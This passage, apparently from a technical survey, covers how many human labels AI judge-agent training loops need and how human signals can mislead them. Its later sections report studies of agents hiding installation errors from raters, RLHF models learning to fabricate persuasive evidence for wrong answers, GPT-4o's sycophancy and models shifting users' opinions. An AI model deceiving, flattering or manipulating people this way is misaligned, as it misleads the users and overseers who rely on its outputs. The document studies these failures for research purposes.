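Choosing between judges also uses up labels, even if no judge trains on them. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a judge's instructions and tests them all on the same 15 cases. Each version truly matches people's scores half the time. If the results are independent, there is a 30% chance that the top-scoring version matches people's scores on at least 80% of the cases. With 10 cases, the chance is 68%. With 400 cases, the top-scoring version would typically match on only about 55%.

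*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a drop that fits this pattern. The judge rated the quality of software repositories from 1 to 5, and its developer tuned the instructions on a small subset until 80% of the ratings matched the reference scores exactly. With the same instructions, only 51.9% of the ratings matched across all 54 repositories. The paper gives the subset's size as 15 in one place and 10 in another. If it was 15, the judge matched the reference scores for 12 of those repositories and for only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

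Overfitting may not explain the whole drop. Senior engineers provided reference scores for only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average scored the other 39. Outside the subset, the judge was therefore being compared with a different labeller as well as tested on new cases.

The same reference scores served for six rounds of changes to the judge:

| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
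|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added checking steps | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for subscription leaks | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

The paper concludes that the judge improved when it had to give its reasons first, but not when the rubric was rewritten. But a match rate on 54 cases has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points, and the best and worst rounds differ by only five repositories. The average error is better evidence for round 6, because it fell well below its range in earlier rounds.

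A frozen holdout, a set of labelled cases that the optimizer never sees, guards against overfitting if it is large enough. In the project's largest test suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain amounts to two cases, though the paper treats this result as its one defensible sign of generalization. Most of the other holdouts had four to eight cases, so a single case could move the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

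### A few thousand examples in self-play

A small set of human examples can still help as a training signal. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, tested this with R-Few, a system in which one copy of a model writes questions and another, the solver, answers them. The question-writer is rewarded most for questions that the solver gets right about half the time. On these questions, the solver is rewarded for matching its own majority answer, so the loop shares the weakness of other self-rewarding methods.

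R-Few gives its question-writer up to five randomly chosen human examples before it writes, and also trains its solver on human examples, with extra weight. The examples come from WebInstruct, a set of about 232,000 questions and answers collected from the web, of which R-Few used either 1% or 5%. These percentages are shares of WebInstruct, not of the training mixture, so they are not comparable with the shares of reference data in the mixing theorems.

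Yu and colleagues compared R-Few with three other systems. R-Zero is a similar loop without human examples. SPICE also uses no human examples, but takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents. General-Reasoner was trained on all of WebInstruct. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, for base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training | WebInstruct examples | 4B model | 8B model |
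|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 0 | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,320 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5% of the data, the larger model beat R-Zero by 3.0 points and slightly outscored General-Reasoner, but the smaller model remained 3.6 points behind General-Reasoner. The human examples account for only part of the gain, because R-Few also changed how the solver selects its questions. Without that step, the larger model's average in mathematics fell by 1.9 points, more than half of its 3.4-point lead over R-Zero in mathematics. SPICE did about as well without any labelled examples, which suggests that existing documents can also anchor a loop when they contain the answers.

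The human examples seemed to keep the questions sensible. R-Zero's questions lost variety during the first 50 training steps and then became extremely long, whereas R-Few's stayed stable in both variety and length. When the researchers drew human examples from one subject, the largest gains were usually in that subject, although mathematics examples helped across more subjects.

All nine benchmarks have answers that a program or another model can check against a key, so none measures human preference. Yu and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. R-Few therefore shows that a few thousand examples can help a model find correct answers, but not how many would keep a judge of essays or advice close to what people want.

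### Several hundred expert scores for a judge

*VeriFine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies open-ended judgments in self-driving. The agent is a driving model that explains what it sees and plans a path. The judge, Claude Opus 5, uses a written rubric to assess, for example, whether the proposed action is safe and whether the explanation covers every relevant object. A much smaller model learns to imitate the judge and supplies the reward, because querying Claude about every output would take too long.

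To calibrate the judge, experts first score a set of the agent's outputs. Another AI system then proposes revisions to the rubric and keeps those that bring the judge's scores closer to the experts' scores. When progress stalls, the experts review the remaining disagreements and the judge's explanations. They can accept the judge's score, correct it, clarify the rubric or change their own score. *APTER* (2026), a related method, also has experts diagnose each disagreement, because the problem may be in the judge, the rubric for that question or the general criteria behind it, and correcting the judge alone would not fix a bad rubric.

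Over three rounds, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores rose from 0.55 to 0.85. Changing only the calibration, with the underlying model fixed, raised it from 0.67 to 0.85. These figures are credible as an audit because a separate group of annotators scored the 732 test outputs without seeing the judge's scores, and their labels were not used to revise the rubric.

The agent's reported improvement, from 68.05 to 83.13, needs more caution because the loop's own final judge produced both scores. A fixed evaluator, which compares each explanation with one checked by experts, measured a smaller rise, from 60.56 to 71.61. This evaluator is also a language model, trained on scores from Claude, GPT and Gemini models, so it may share some of the judge's errors. The average distance between the planned path and the real driver's path barely changed, falling from 2.14 to 2.12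 metres, though training did not reward the path directly.

Zhou and colleagues also trained agents on randomly chosen driving scenarios, so that only the judge differed between rounds:

| Judge supplying the reward | Fixed evaluator, random scenarios | Fixed evaluator, selected scenarios | Final judge, selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.6 | 60.6 | 68.1 |
| Round 1 | 58.7 | 67.3 | 77.5 |
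| Round 2 | 65.3 | 70.6 | 79.6 |
| Round 3 | 68.5 | 71.6 | 83.1 |

On random scenarios, training against the round 1 judge, which used 433 expert-scored outputs, made the agent slightly worse according to the fixed evaluator. The round 2 judge used 179 more outputs, chosen from difficult cases the improved agent had produced, and the agent trained against it scored 6.6 points higher. Round 3 rebalanced the rubric without new cases. A few hundred well-chosen labels can therefore make a large difference to a judge that already has a capable model and a detailed rubric.

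Experts checked 612 outputs for calibration and 732 for testing the judge. They also checked 4,906 scenarios for monitoring and testing the agent, so most of the human work went into finding out whether the loop was improving.

### How many labels an audit needs

An audit needs a random sample of the agent's outputs. If people label n outputs and find that a share p are right, the 95% margin of error is about

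1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 400 labels and a proportion near 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±4.9 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so 1,600 give about ±2.5 points. The total number of outputs hardly affects the margin, provided it is much larger than the sample.

The judge–truth gap has a similar margin. Suppose the judge accepts 60 wrong answers and rejects 20 right ones among 400 outputs. The gap is (60 − 20)/400, or 10 points, with a margin of ±4.3 points. Detecting a change between rounds is harder because both audits contain sampling error. With 400 labels in each round, the margin for the change is about ±6 points, so a 5-point increase in the gap could easily be missed. With 1,600 labels in each round, the margin is about ±3 points.

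Humans have to label outputs from the current agent because the judge's errors depend on what it is judging. In Zhou's mathematics experiment, subtracting the pre-training gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the agent's accuracy from the final acceptance rate would have put accuracy at 43%, when it was 20%. VeriFine's round 1 judge had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores on the original agent's outputs, but only 0.07 on a later set from the updated agent. The later set was chosen to favour difficult cases and disagreements, so the drop to 0.07 overstates how much the judge had deteriorated on typical outputs. Human scores on a random sample of the updated agent's outputs would have measured that deterioration directly.

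Detecting rare but severe errors takes much larger samples. If one output in 1,000 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 400 labeled outputs has only a 33% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 labels, or about 30,000 if the rate is one in 10,000. Finding no severe errors among 400 outputs shows only that the rate is probably below 0.75%.

### Correcting many judge scores with a few labels

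A small number of human labels gives a noisy estimate, and judge scores can be biased however many there are. Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. It is a general method for drawing valid conclusions from a small set of real observations and a large set of machine predictions.

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs and people label a random 400 of them, as in the example above. They find that 280 are right (70%), while the judge accepts 320 (80%), so the judge overrates the agent by 10 points on this sample. If the judge accepts 82% of the other 9,600 outputs, subtracting those 10 points gives an estimated accuracy of 72%.

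On average, this correction removes the judge's bias even if no one knows its cause, such as a preference for long answers or confident language. It requires only that the 400 labelled outputs be randomly sampled from the same agent. But it improves precision only slightly here, from a margin of ±4.5 points with the human labels alone to ±4.3.

A refinement reduces the judge's influence when its scores are unreliable. In this example, the best version gives the corrected estimate a weight of 0.54 and the plain human average a weight of 0.46. The margin falls to ±3.9, about what 520 human labels would give on their own, so the 9,600 extra judge scores narrow it as much as about 120 more human labels would.

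A more accurate judge saves far more human labels. If the agent is right half the time and the judge misgrades 5% of both right and wrong answers, 400 human labels combined with the judge's grades can give as much precision as about 2,100 human labels alone.

The cost of labels also affects how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the best share of outputs for people to label at random under a fixed budget:

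share = √(cost ratio × M / (V − M)).

The cost ratio is the price of a judge score divided by the price of a human score. M is the average squared difference between the judge and human scores, and V is the variance of the human scores. When M is close to or above V, the judge is not worth using and people should score everything.

Suppose a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge score. For the accurate judge, M is 0.05 and V is 0.25, so people should label 5% of outputs. This gives the same precision as human labels alone for 29% of the cost. For the judge in the 400-label example, M is 0.20 and V is 0.21, so people should label 45% of outputs, and the saving is less than 1%.

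### When the judge is no better than the agent

The savings are smallest where developers most want them, when a new agent may be better than the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit for outputs that are either right or wrong. Let b be the share of the agent's outputs that are right, and let the agreement be the share on which the judge's verdict matches the true one. If

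0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b,

no unbiased method can make human labels worth more than twice their number. The judge can therefore save at most half the labels, however many outputs it scores. The theorem assumes that people label a random sample and that the method uses only the scores, with no model of which prompts are harder.

Suppose the agent is right 90% of the time and the judge agrees with human labels 90% of the time. A judge that accepts every answer reaches this agreement rate because it errs only on the agent's mistakes, but it saves no human labels. If half the judge's errors are on right answers and half on wrong ones, each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without a judge. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, and each human label is worth 1.8.

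A judge with high agreement can also rank agents incorrectly. At 90% agreement, it could overrate one agent by 10 points and underrate another by 10. A developer who compares two rounds of a loop by judge scores alone could therefore get their order wrong even if the true difference were nearly 20 points.

In experiments with a knowledge test and a chatbot test, Dorner and colleagues usually found savings of less than half, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model it graded. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. The savings exceeded half mainly when leading models judged much weaker ones.

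A better judge raises this limit. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, one human label can be worth up to four. When judging is easier than doing the task, as when a program checks a calculation, a judge can save many labels even if the agent is very capable. But when the agent and judge are the same model, as in self-rewarding loops, a developer has no reason to expect the judge to save many labels without evidence that the model judges better than it answers.

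### Which outputs people should label

Random sampling uses many labels on outputs that the judge scores correctly. Labelers can instead sample more often where the judge is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, showed how to do this without biasing the estimate. Each output must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and the correction from each selected output counts in inverse proportion to that chance. For example, if an output has a 10% chance of selection, its correction counts ten times.

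The cost-optimal version selects each output for human labeling with probability proportional to the judge's expected root-mean-square error, up to a threshold above which people label every output. If the judge is equally unreliable everywhere, this reduces to random sampling and saves nothing further.

Developers must estimate that expected error, and the estimate is least reliable when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs contain a mistake that the judge accepts with confidence, so each has only a 1% chance of being selected for human labeling. There is a 37% chance that people label none of them. When they find one, it counts 100 times and the estimate jumps. If people instead label 400 outputs chosen purely at random, the chance of missing all 100 is below 2%.

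*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates worse in this way. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses the problem by learning from data how the chance of selection should depend on the uncertainty score.

Disagreement between judges is another common guide to where human labels are needed, but it misses the errors that judges share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong on about 29 verdicts in 1,000, and labelling only their disagreements would have missed every one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three leading models with scientists who had marked whether answers met each item of a rubric. On a 100-point accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight, the models scored between 79.4 and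 81.3. A verdict based on their unanimous agreement scored 80.3, no better than a single judge.

A developer can also concentrate on outputs that have become more likely since the last audit. This is a good way to find new tricks, such as the invented usage policies that fooled two outside judges. But most of the final gap in Zhou's experiment existed before training, and a search limited to recent changes could miss such errors.

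| Where people label | Errors it finds efficiently | Shared errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Common ones of any kind | Rare ones |
| Where the judge is uncertain | Those on borderline outputs | Those that all judges make with confidence |
| Where judges disagree | Those that only some judges make | Those that all judges make |
| Where the agent has recently moved | New ways of exploiting the judge | Those present from the start |

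All four approaches select from what the agent already produces, so finding good answers that it never gives still takes deliberate exploration.

Targeted labels are most useful for rare errors. Suppose 100 of 100,000 outputs contain severe errors, and a filter flags 2,000 outputs that include 80 of them. Labelling 400 flagged outputs would find about 16 severe errors, whereas labelling 400 random outputs would probably find none. The other 20 errors are scattered among the 98,000 unflagged outputs, and labelling 400 of those at random would almost certainly find none of them.

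A developer with 1,000 labels per round could therefore use 600 on targeted outputs to train the judge and 400 on random outputs for the audit. In Sarr's experiment, 10% true labels greatly improved the agent, which is a reason to use some labels for training. After the audit, the developer can add its 400 labels to the training data, because the next round needs a fresh sample from the new agent.

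## What if the human signal is itself wrong, or changed by the loop?

More human labels make training and audits more precise, but that helps only if the labels reflect what people want. A judge fitted to trusted labels can still be far from the human target, and nothing in the loop measures this distance. The distance can be large because raters do not see what the agent did, they answer a different question, the agent has changed their minds, or they want incompatible things.

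### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who see only a record of the agent's work, such as a log file. A rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers the record with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the work looks and trains the agent to maximize that.

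One example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. If the log is empty, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried one.

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, and a hidden failure −7, because nobody knows to repair it. Not trying is worth 0. A user who sees a silent log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, and so values the log at −0.7.

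| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the user's eye |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and reports errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | −0.5 | 2.65 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.7 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors, even though doing nothing would be better. Fresh labels don't correct this as long as users keep reading silent logs the same way.

Hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once users think a silent log has more than a 71% chance of hiding a failure. But suspicion causes a different problem in another of the researchers' examples, where the log is silent when an installation succeeds and a suspicious user assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not read.

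Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and they proved that at least one must occur whenever the agent that looks best and the agent that is best are different. The proof assumes that each course of events produces one definite record. It rests on an identity:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The agent that looks best has a higher apparent value than the truly best agent but a lower true value. So its value must be overestimated by more, or underestimated by less, than the truly best agent's.

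Telling the learning algorithm what raters believe sometimes helps. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy. A version given the raters' exact beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The remaining difficulty is that a successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no set of ratings can reveal how much users would mind the suppression.

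### Wrong answers that became more persuasive

Raters can also miss errors that are visible to them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained language models on rewards that imitate human approval, then asked people to check the models' outputs. On reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and the model's argument for it against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. On programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

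| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judge trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, judge trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty does not explain the rise. The evaluators did not try less hard either; on programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

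The trained models had learned to fabricate more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. The misleading behavior therefore seems to come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

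The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test retraining because the judges stayed frozen. But a judge refitted on these evaluators' labels would have learned that most of the wrong reading answers were right. An audit using the same evaluators would have shown an improvement that did not exist, and a larger sample would only have made the false result look more certain.

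Experience with an agent does not reliably make people better at judging it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five hard reasoning questions with an assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%. Raters who never learn the correct answers may keep trusting an agent that is always wrong.

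### What better-informed raters can fix

Giving raters more information, the natural remedy, can also persuade them to accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of cases correctly, barely better than guessing. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised this to 58.3%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers people accepted from about 53% to 58%.

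People did better when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. Their accuracy was 60.4%, and they accepted about 47% of wrong answers. With 25 people per condition and eight problems each, this gain over seeing the answer alone could be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, raters who are wrong about 40% of the time can do only a little to keep the judge's rewards close to what humans want.

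A model could also read the full record on the rater's behalf. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proved that such a monitor can remove the incentive to deceive if the penalties are large enough and the checks on the monitor's claims have only small errors.

These aids work best when someone can eventually find out the truth, as with a failed installation or a faulty program. They help much less with advice whose consequences take years to appear, and they can't help if the rater is reporting something other than quality.

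### Approval is a different target

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

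Unlike the user with the silent log, these users could read the whole reply, and their ratings may have been honest. But a thumbs-up only shows that someone liked a reply, and people can like replies that aren't good for them.

The weight on such a signal can decide the outcome. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply to a poor business plan at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Collecting more ratings would measure approval more precisely without changing either result.

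The tests before release had the same weakness. User approval had helped train the model, so it was poor evidence that the training had worked. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because those users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

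OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that fresher data and changes to memory may also have contributed. The account covers a single update, so it does not show where repeated training on thumbs-up data would settle.

The agent can't change written principles by persuasion, but they affect training only when a person or model applies them to particular replies, and that judgment can be wrong in all the ways a preference label can. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release specifically tracked whether the model complied. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy. Principles give testers something definite to check, but they don't settle what to do when two principles conflict, or when people disagree about what one of them requires.

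In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it helps less if the agent has changed what satisfies them.

### Why a signal the agent can move is not an anchor

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob values this at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has made him a believer. If leaving him alone scores 0, influencing him breaks even after two steps and gains 100 with every step after that. A system that maximizes Bob's ratings over a long enough period will therefore turn him, with his eventual approval, into a conspiracy theorist.

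A longer horizon makes this problem worse, although it can help with clickbait, because users eventually lose trust and the ratings fall. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to scoring everything by a person's final preferences, because raters respond after they have read the output. Under that objective, a system can raise its score by influencing Bob even in a single step, since only the changed Bob gives a score.

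In a small model, people value an answer at 10, the judge scores it 4, and each round of refitting moves the judge's score halfway to people's current view. If people's view stays fixed, the judge converges to 10. If using the agent also moves people's view a tenth of the way towards the judge's score each round, both converge to 9. With a judge that starts at 16, both converge to 11. The endpoint then depends on where the judge started, which a true anchor would prevent.

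Influence also makes the loop settle sooner. The gap between judge and people shrinks by 50% per round when people don't move, and by 60% when they move a tenth of the way toward the judge. If they move halfway, both reach 7 after one round, and from then on an audit with fresh, honest labels would find no gap.

Here the labellers' underlying opinion changes, as users' preferences do in the loop that Wei and colleagues analysed. This is worse than the influence in Hardt's model, where the current score sways labellers but their underlying opinion stays constant.

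### Evidence that people do move

Ordinary conversations with a language model can shift people's opinions even when the model isn't instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 616 people on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some participants talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. Opinions moved towards the model's position when the researchers assigned it one, and in a pro-feminist direction when they did not.

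The study covered one topic and one model, and it measured opinions soon after the conversation, so it does not show how long the change lasted. It also does not show that anyone was misled, since people may have heard good arguments. Either way, labels collected after such conversations in an agent–judge loop partly reflect the model's influence.

Asking users whether they are happy is unlikely to reveal this. The model flattered or accommodated users in nearly all the conversations, which affected how they experienced the exchange but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. But Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, so its role remains unclear. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people whom a chatbot had steered towards sponsored products valued their choices at least as much as people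 who had chosen freely. When the products were labelled as sponsored and participants were warned beforehand, 55.5% chose one, compared with about 61% otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance.

Opinion surveys can miss some influence too. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

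### Judgements made before exposure

A developer could collect people's judgements before they use the agent and keep those judgements fixed. In the small model, the judge would then converge to 10, people's original view, however far their views later moved. This would also protect Bob if the developer asked him before he saw any conspiracy theories.

But early judgements are not always better. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer asks him, the agent will try to keep him believing in them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Retraining may not end it, because someone whose views the agent has entrenched will restate them. A fixed set of judgements also rules out legitimate changes of mind, such as a student coming to value a subject.

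Serving a person's original preferences can even require influencing that person. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, the agent may then do nothing.

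We still need a way to tell good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes comparing how people's opinions change after they talk to a model with how opinions changed in deliberative polls, where people study and discuss an issue together. If the changes match, the model's influence looks more like that of informed debate. The comparison needs an existing poll on the same question, and it assumes that the poll moved people in the right direction.

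### When no score fits

Even fully informed raters whom no agent has influenced may not have a single r* between them. Consider three equal groups of people ranking three answers:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Everyone's ranking is consistent. Yet two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

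Dong and colleagues use the same cycle to show that no judge that gives each answer a single score can fit such data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds preference requires a score lead of log 2, or about 0.69. A must therefore lead B by 0.69, B must lead C by the same amount, and so must C lead A. These leads add up to 2.08, but they should add up to zero because the cycle ends at the score where it started.

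If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts a 50% preference each time. More labels don't improve the fit. Equal scores also satisfy Dong and colleagues' fixed-point condition, so the agent can keep whatever mixture of answers it started with.

Uneven data give a more misleading result. If people compare only A with B and B with C, a judge can fit their choices perfectly by scoring A above B and B above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do. The agent's outputs determine which pairs people see, so the loop can influence which option the judge scores highest.

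It is unclear how often this matters. Dong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of annotators grows, but one cycle in a large set of preferences may affect very few of the agent's answers.

### When curating one model harms another

Curating data for one model's users can also make another model serve its own users less well. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies what happens when two models train partly on each other's outputs and the first receives a larger share of human-curated data. In a simulation with two simple statistical models, both became better aligned with their own users when the coupling between them was weak (0.2). When the coupling was strong (0.9), extra curation still improved the first model's alignment but worsened the second's.

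In the simulation, the direct effect on the second model was favourable at every coupling strength. The harm came from the repeated exchange between the models, and a simplified version can reproduce it. In this version, each model's outputs are described by two features, such as warmth and detail, so any change is an arrow on a plane. Curation pushes the first model one unit in a direction that both groups of users like. The second model copies each change, scaled by t and rotated by 60 degrees because it mixes the features, and the first model copies the result back.

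The first exchange moves the second model by 0.5t in the direction users like. The next contributes −0.5t², and the one after that −t³, because the direction of movement keeps rotating. Over all exchanges, the system converges to a total of +0.07 with weak coupling (t = 0.2) and −0.40 with strong coupling (t = 0.9). The first model ends up 1.07 units in the liked direction with weak coupling and 0.60 with strong coupling, so its developer would see a benefit in either case.

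Real data can limit the damage. The paper proves that if the share of real data is above a threshold, the final alignment differs from the result of training on real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the share of synthetic data. Both models therefore stay close to the preferences in the real data, which may suit one group better than the other.

### Reporting disagreement instead of averaging it

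*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that standard reward modelling treats disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed preference. A developer could instead record, for each pair of answers, how many people prefer each one. In the three-answer example, that record would be exact and would show a cycle, which a single score represents as indifference.

The agent still has to answer somehow. If it gives A, B and C a third of the time each, no single answer beats this mixture in a majority vote, but whichever answer comes up, two-thirds of people would have preferred a particular alternative. When an answer affects only the person who asked, the agent can avoid this problem by giving each group its favourite. That doesn't settle shared rules, such as which dangerous requests to refuse, and tailoring every answer to what the user likes can bring back the kind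 of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a model update.

Preference data also rarely show why raters disagree. They typically contain only the prompt, the answers, the choice and perhaps the time, so a developer usually can't tell whether a rater holds different values, missed an error, or judged differently because of their state at the time. The distinction matters because a developer should correct a missed error but has no such right to correct someone's values.
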